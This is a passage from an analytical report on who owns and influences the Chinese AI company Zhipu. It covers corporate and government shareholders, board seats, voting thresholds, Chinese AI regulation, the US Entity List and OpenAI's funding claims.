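Aramco's 1.23% stake gave it very little power. Until the listing, Zhipu's pre-IPO investors had a standard package of special rights, including rights to company information, which may have mattered more to a foreign state company than votes. But Zhipu described these rights for the investors as a group, and there is no sign that Aramco's fund, Prosperity7, chose a director or had its own veto.

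Aramco did not need shares to use Zhipu's technology, because Zhipu publishes many of its models for anyone to download and installs others on customers' own machines. An early stake might have helped Aramco get support or a partnership in Saudi Arabia, but the simplest motive is financial. Prosperity7 is a venture fund, and Zhipu was one of the few leading Chinese model developers open to foreign money.

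### Shareholders that sell rival models

Most of these investors also compete with Zhipu. Zhipu's prospectus ranks it second in China by 2024 revenue from large language models, just ahead of an unnamed "Company B" with RMB0.30 billion. Company B was founded in 1999, is based in Hangzhou and is listed in both Hong Kong and New York. It can only be Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and sells access to them through its cloud business.

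Tencent has the Hunyuan models, Ant has Ling, Meituan has LongCat and Xiaomi has MiMo. Alibaba and Tencent had released their own models before they invested in Zhipu, so they weren't investing as a substitute for building their own, but Meituan invested two years before it released LongCat. In the summer of 2023 Meituan was also buying Light Year, an AI start-up founded by one of its co-founders, and it seems to have been trying several ways into AI at once.

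For Alibaba and Tencent, a stake in Zhipu looks like a hedge. If Zhipu's models overtook their own, they would own part of the company. Alibaba has spread its investments widely. *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*, an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, names it as a cornerstone investor in MiniMax, a rival developer that listed in Hong Kong the day after Zhipu.

Alibaba and Tencent may also have invested to win cloud sales. Zhipu rents much of its computing power, and the two companies are among China's largest sellers of it, so some of their investment could return to them as revenue. This is a guess, because it is not clear how much Zhipu spends with either company. Lei Jun's interest could be in devices, since Zhipu's models run on phones and cars, among other products.

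These small stakes do not stop Zhipu and its shareholders from competing. If anything, they create a conflict of interest, because Zhipu had reason to be careful about what it told shareholders who sell rival models.

### No sales so far

None of the six could sell in 2026, because the lock-up on pre-IPO shares lasts until January 2027. News reports up to July mention no new purchases by any of them.

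Their percentages have still fallen. 鲍 reported that Zhipu planned to issue 19.8 million new H shares in the July placement, at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each. That is less than a quarter of the number its mandate allowed. The placement would reduce the six investors' combined stake from 12.8% to 12.3%, and Meituan's to 3.7%. The September issues will have lowered these figures slightly further.

The companies are better placed than the governments to sell in January. Ant, Tencent, Duoxiang, Shunying and Prosperity7 converted all their shares into H shares at the listing, and the share totals imply that Meituan did too. If so, the six hold 57.2 million H shares, nearly a third of the H shares that the pre-IPO investors and staff partnerships will be free to sell. The nine government funds converted well under half of theirs. Full conversion suggests that the corporate investors wanted to be able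 to sell, though it doesn't commit them to selling.

On paper, they have a great deal to gain from selling. At the closing price on 8 July, their shares were worth about HK$104 billion, some sixty times what they had paid for new shares. How much they would get in January is very uncertain. Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026) reported that the share price nearly halved in two weeks in June.

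## How far ownership gives the Chinese state a say

The government funds have very little formal power over Zhipu. They had more before the listing, when pre-IPO investors held special rights that have since ended. There is no sign that any government fund ever had a director on its board. The state has more power over the company through regulation, which would apply whoever owned the shares.

### The special rights and how they ended

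Zhipu gave its pre-IPO investors the rights that venture investors usually ask for. They could nominate directors, receive company information, subscribe for new shares, and buy or sell alongside other holders. They also had priority in a liquidation, protection if Zhipu later sold shares at a lower price, and redemption rights, which let them make Zhipu buy back their shares. The investors also approved Zhipu's annual budget, but Zhipu did not disclose how they voted, so it is unclear whether a single fund could have blocked it.

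Redemption was probably the strongest of these rights. The nine government funds had paid RMB3.9 billion for their shares, and Zhipu had RMB2.55 billion in cash at the end of June 2025. It could not have bought them all out with its own cash, which would have given it a good reason to keep them content. How serious this threat was depends on when the investors could redeem, which Zhipu did not publish.

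On 27 June 2025, just before Zhipu first applied to list, its shareholders signed an agreement to end the special rights. The redemption rights stopped before the application, but would have revived if Zhipu had withdrawn it, a regulator or the exchange had refused it, or the listing had taken more than 12 months. All the other rights ended automatically just before trading began in January 2026. The funds that joined in May 2025 therefore had active redemption rights for about a month.

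### Who sits on the board

Zhipu's board has nine seats. At the listing, founders held three of them and people from outside investors held two.

| Director | Seat | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Debing | Executive, chairman | Founder |
| Zhang Peng | Executive, chief executive | Founder |
| Zhang Xiaohan | Executive, employee director | Manager of Zhipu's data labelling and its Qingyan chatbot |
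| Li Juanzi | Non-executive | Founder and Tsinghua professor |
| Li Jiaqing | Non-executive | President of Legend Capital |
| Wang Meng | Non-executive | Investment director at Ant |
| Yang Qiang | Independent | AI researcher and co-founder of the AI company 4Paradigm |
| Xie Deren | Independent | Accounting professor at Tsinghua |
| Tang Ying | Independent | Advertising executive |

Legend Capital nominated Li Jiaqing under its special right, and he joined the board in February 2023. Zhipu did not say who nominated Wang, but Ant very probably did, since he was working there when he joined in August 2024. Both men kept their seats after the nomination rights ended.

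Li Jiaqing is the closest thing to a director representing public investors, because two of Legend Capital's three funds hold mostly public money. But a private firm chose him, and he joined the board more than a year before either of those two funds invested.

None of the nine directors came from a government fund, and Zhipu mentioned no board observers. Zhipu did not list former directors, so a fund could in theory have had a director who left before the prospectus appeared. That director would have served only briefly, because the first government fund bought its shares in November 2024 and the present board was complete by June 2025.

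The board has changed since the listing. Xu Wenming became an independent director on 22 June 2026, according to *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS (02513): Xu Wenming appointed as independent non-executive director* (2026). He also became chairman of the remuneration committee and a member of the nomination committee. He probably replaced Tang Ying, who had held both committee posts.

### What the funds could do with their votes

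After the July 2026 placement, the nine funds held about 14.1% of Zhipu, assuming it issued all the shares it planned to. The table compares that stake with the thresholds in Zhipu's articles and China's Company Law.

| Action | Support needed | One fund alone | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a resolution | 1% of shares | Eight of the nine could | Yes |
| Ask to inspect the accounting books | 3% of shares, held for 180 days | Only Tianjin's Haihe fund | Yes |
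| Request a shareholders' meeting | 10% of shares | No | Yes |
| Defeat a special resolution | More than a third of votes cast | No | Not if the founders support it |
| Elect or remove a director | More than half of votes cast | No | Not if the founders oppose it |

If the board and its audit committee both refused to call a meeting, shareholders who had owned 10% of the shares for 90 days could call one. The nine funds could therefore force a public vote on a proposal, but they would need the support of many other shareholders to win it.

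The government funds could not, on their own, block a change to the articles of association that the founders wanted. The funds own 65.8 million shares and the founders' voting group 133.0 million. If nobody else voted, the funds would cast 33.1% of the votes, just short of the third they need. Any other votes in favour would reduce their share further. At 80% turnout, they would need allies with another 12.5% of the company.

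The nine may not be able to act as one bloc, because private managers vote the Tianjin and Pudong funds. The other seven hold about 9.0%, which is too little to request a shareholders' meeting. The three Beijing funds are the most natural allies, since the two districts answer to the city, but together they hold only about 4.5%.

Adding the three other funds with provincial, national or Xiamen links would bring the total to 17.7%, enough to defeat a special resolution if less than about 53% of the shares were voted. But Legend Capital manages two of those three funds, so a private firm would have to vote with the state.

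Cumulative voting would give the funds a better chance of electing a director. Under it, shareholders get one vote per share for each open seat and may give all their votes to one candidate. If Zhipu filled its eight elected seats this way in a single ballot, a bloc with just over a ninth of the votes could guarantee itself one seat. The Company Law allows cumulative voting, but Zhipu's published summary of its articles does not mention it.

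There is no public evidence that the funds vote together. Zhipu said that, as far as it knew, its pre-IPO investors were independent of one another except for links it disclosed, such as a shared manager. Companies listed in Hong Kong publish the total votes for and against each resolution but generally not how each shareholder voted, so undisclosed coordination would be hard to detect.

### No Party clause or golden share found

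The published summary of Zhipu's articles contains no clause on the Communist Party. The full articles may have one, because Zhipu modelled them on the securities regulator's guidelines, which include a standard sentence on Party organisations. Regardless of their articles, companies must provide the conditions for Party activities under the Company Law. Zhipu had 883 employees in mid-2025, so it very probably has a Party branch.

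A Party branch doesn't necessarily have power over the business. State-owned companies often require in their articles of association that the Party committee discuss major decisions before the board does. Nothing suggests that Zhipu has such a rule.

Zhipu also does not appear to have a golden share, a small state stake that carries special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received a seat on the subsidiary's board. At Zhipu, domestic shares and H shares carry the same rights to dividends and other distributions, each share has one vote, and no government investor has a reserved board seat.

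Golden shares are often held in subsidiaries, so Zhipu's subsidiaries matter too. The prospectus shows that Zhipu wholly owns all of them except Beijing Knowledge Huixing, which holds a licence to provide internet information services. Hainan Hezun, an investment company, owns 30% of that subsidiary and 0.75% of Zhipu itself. Zhipu did not trace Hezun's owners, but nothing connects Hezun to the state, and a 30% stake looks more like an ordinary joint venture than a golden share.

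### Regulation reaches further than shares

China's AI rules give officials more direct influence over a chatbot's answers than any Zhipu shareholder has. Regulations on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose public services could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. To pass a test set by a 2024 technical standard, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it was not supposed to answer.

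Zhipu has benefited from complying early. Its Qingyan chatbot was among the first Chinese products to complete the registration. Zhipu later cited Qingyan's launch and early registration as the main reason its valuation rose from RMB7.2 billion to RMB12.0 billion between two funding rounds in 2024.

The state also controls Zhipu's access to the stock market. A Chinese company must file an overseas listing with the national securities regulator, which can stop it on national security grounds. If the regulator had refused the Hong Kong listing, the investors' redemption rights would have come back into force. The planned Shanghai listing needs official approval too.

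The National Intelligence Law of 2017 could also matter in a dispute over data, because it requires organisations to support state intelligence work whether or not the state owns any of their shares. Zhipu stores its domestic users' personal information in China and that of its Z.ai website's users in Singapore. It has sent some data from the overseas service, mainly anonymous technical data, to China for processing.

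### The state as customer and sponsor

Zhipu sells to public bodies, but the identifiable sales are small. It described its five largest customers in each period without naming them, and some descriptions clearly point to the public sector. The table includes China's main telecoms operators because they are state-controlled.

| Period | Identifiable state customers among the five largest | Share of revenue |
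|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Beijing agency for science and technology policy | 11.4% |
| 2023 | None | – |
| 2024 | Public university in Shenzhen; research arm of a telecoms operator | 14.5% |
| First half of 2025 | Ningxia branch of a telecoms operator | 9.9% |

These shares are minimums because they leave out smaller customers and public projects that Zhipu may have won through private contractors. In 2022 a Beijing organisation that trains science and technology staff, probably also a public body, accounted for another 4.9%.

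The identified sales total about RMB71 million over three and a half years, less than 2% of what the nine government funds paid for shares. Losing these customers would have hurt Zhipu's revenue but not threatened its survival, whereas losing funding could have.

Public support for Zhipu's computing is harder to measure. In the first half of 2025, its five largest suppliers all sold it computing services and together received half of its spending on purchases. One is a cloud provider owned by a large Chinese internet company. Zhipu described the other four only as IT companies in Beijing and Jiaxing, so they could include state-owned computing centres. Chinese cities often subsidise computing for AI developers, but there is no good figure for what Zhipu has received. A common tax benefit for high-tech companies, a reduced 15% rate on profits, is worth little to Zhipu while it makes losses.

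Zhipu said that it was helping to build national and municipal AI model platforms in Southeast Asia. A Malaysian telecoms company accounted for 9.4% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025. Such projects can serve China's foreign policy as well as help Zhipu's sales, but a company with no state shareholders could win them too.

### The US Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, saying they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu strongly objected, saying the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

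The US Commerce Department's published reason for adding Zhipu to the Entity List concerns the company's activities and does not mention its shareholders. The department can list a company, state-owned or not, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Four government funds had already invested RMB1.95 billion in Zhipu before the listing, and officials may have considered this, but the department did not publish its evidence.

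The listing cut Zhipu off from American chips. The company had earlier bought hardware containing them, but it had bought nothing subject to US export controls since August 2023. After the listing, it bought no AI chips at all and instead rented computing power from Chinese cloud companies. By late December 2025 it had not applied for removal from the list, though it said it intended to.

American restrictions may have made Zhipu more dependent on the Chinese state. Half of the government funds' money arrived after the US added Zhipu to its Entity List, and Zhipu excluded US investors from its Hong Kong share offering. The timing doesn't prove that the restrictions led to the later government investments, because some of them may already have been under discussion.

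### OpenAI's $1.4 billion

In a June 2025 post, OpenAI described Zhipu as a leading part of the Chinese Communist Party's effort to spread Chinese AI abroad. OpenAI said that the company had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment and that its leaders often met Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang. According to OpenAI, the aim was to establish Chinese systems in emerging markets before American or European rivals could.

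OpenAI's investment figure is too high if it refers to money paid for new shares. Zhipu raised RMB8.36 billion (about $1.2 billion) from all investors before its listing. The nine government funds supplied about $540 million of that, and the widest count of state-linked funds brings the total to about $600 million. OpenAI may have included announced commitments that Zhipu never received as equity, as some press reports seem to have done.

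Zhipu does not appear to have responded directly to the figure. OpenAI competes with Zhipu and was promoting American AI to foreign governments at the time, so it had an interest in making Zhipu look like an arm of the state. OpenAI's claims about official meetings and overseas projects are more plausible than its figure, but they describe influence that does not depend on share ownership.

### Direction, or competition for growth?

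The state could still use its funding to direct Zhipu. Some of the money came from guidance funds, which governments set up to serve industrial policy, and a company losing money as fast as Zhipu might follow a city's wishes even if no vote or written condition required it to. Zhipu's Tianjin subsidiary, whose registered capital matches the Haihe fund's investment, could be an example.

The cities that invested seem to have wanted different things, since an office in Chengdu doesn't benefit Zhuhai. They also bought late, mostly at the highest price of any funding round, and apparently without a board seat. This looks more like local governments competing for a growing company than a coordinated attempt to control it.

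Research on Chinese venture capital suggests that government investors interfere, though it does not measure how much they influence companies like Zhipu. *Investing with the Government*, a 2024 paper by the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, describes an experiment with fund managers and the investors who supply their capital. The participants, who together managed nearly $1 trillion, rated invented profiles of possible partners with randomly varied features. They knew that their answers would help match them with real partners.

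On average, private fund managers disliked investors with government ties, and the best-performing managers disliked them most. Managers of government-owned firms did not. Further survey evidence suggested that the main reason for the dislike was political interference in decisions. For Zhipu, the finding is most relevant to the privately managed Tianjin and Pudong funds, where district officials might influence how a manager votes without having a vote themselves.

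Another 2024 paper, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared government and private venture funds in China. Government funds tended to back companies that looked weaker at the time of investment but later grew faster, and private funds often invested after them. Zhipu, by contrast, had private investors for years before the first government fund bought shares, which makes it less likely that the cities shaped its early direction.

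The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that shareholdings are a poor guide to state influence over Chinese companies. They found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms had belonged to official bodies such as people's congresses. Membership does not show that officials gave these firms orders. What is known about Zhipu is consistent with their argument. In April 2025 two national ministries named its chief executive, Zhang Peng, a "model worker", although neither appears among its traced shareholders.
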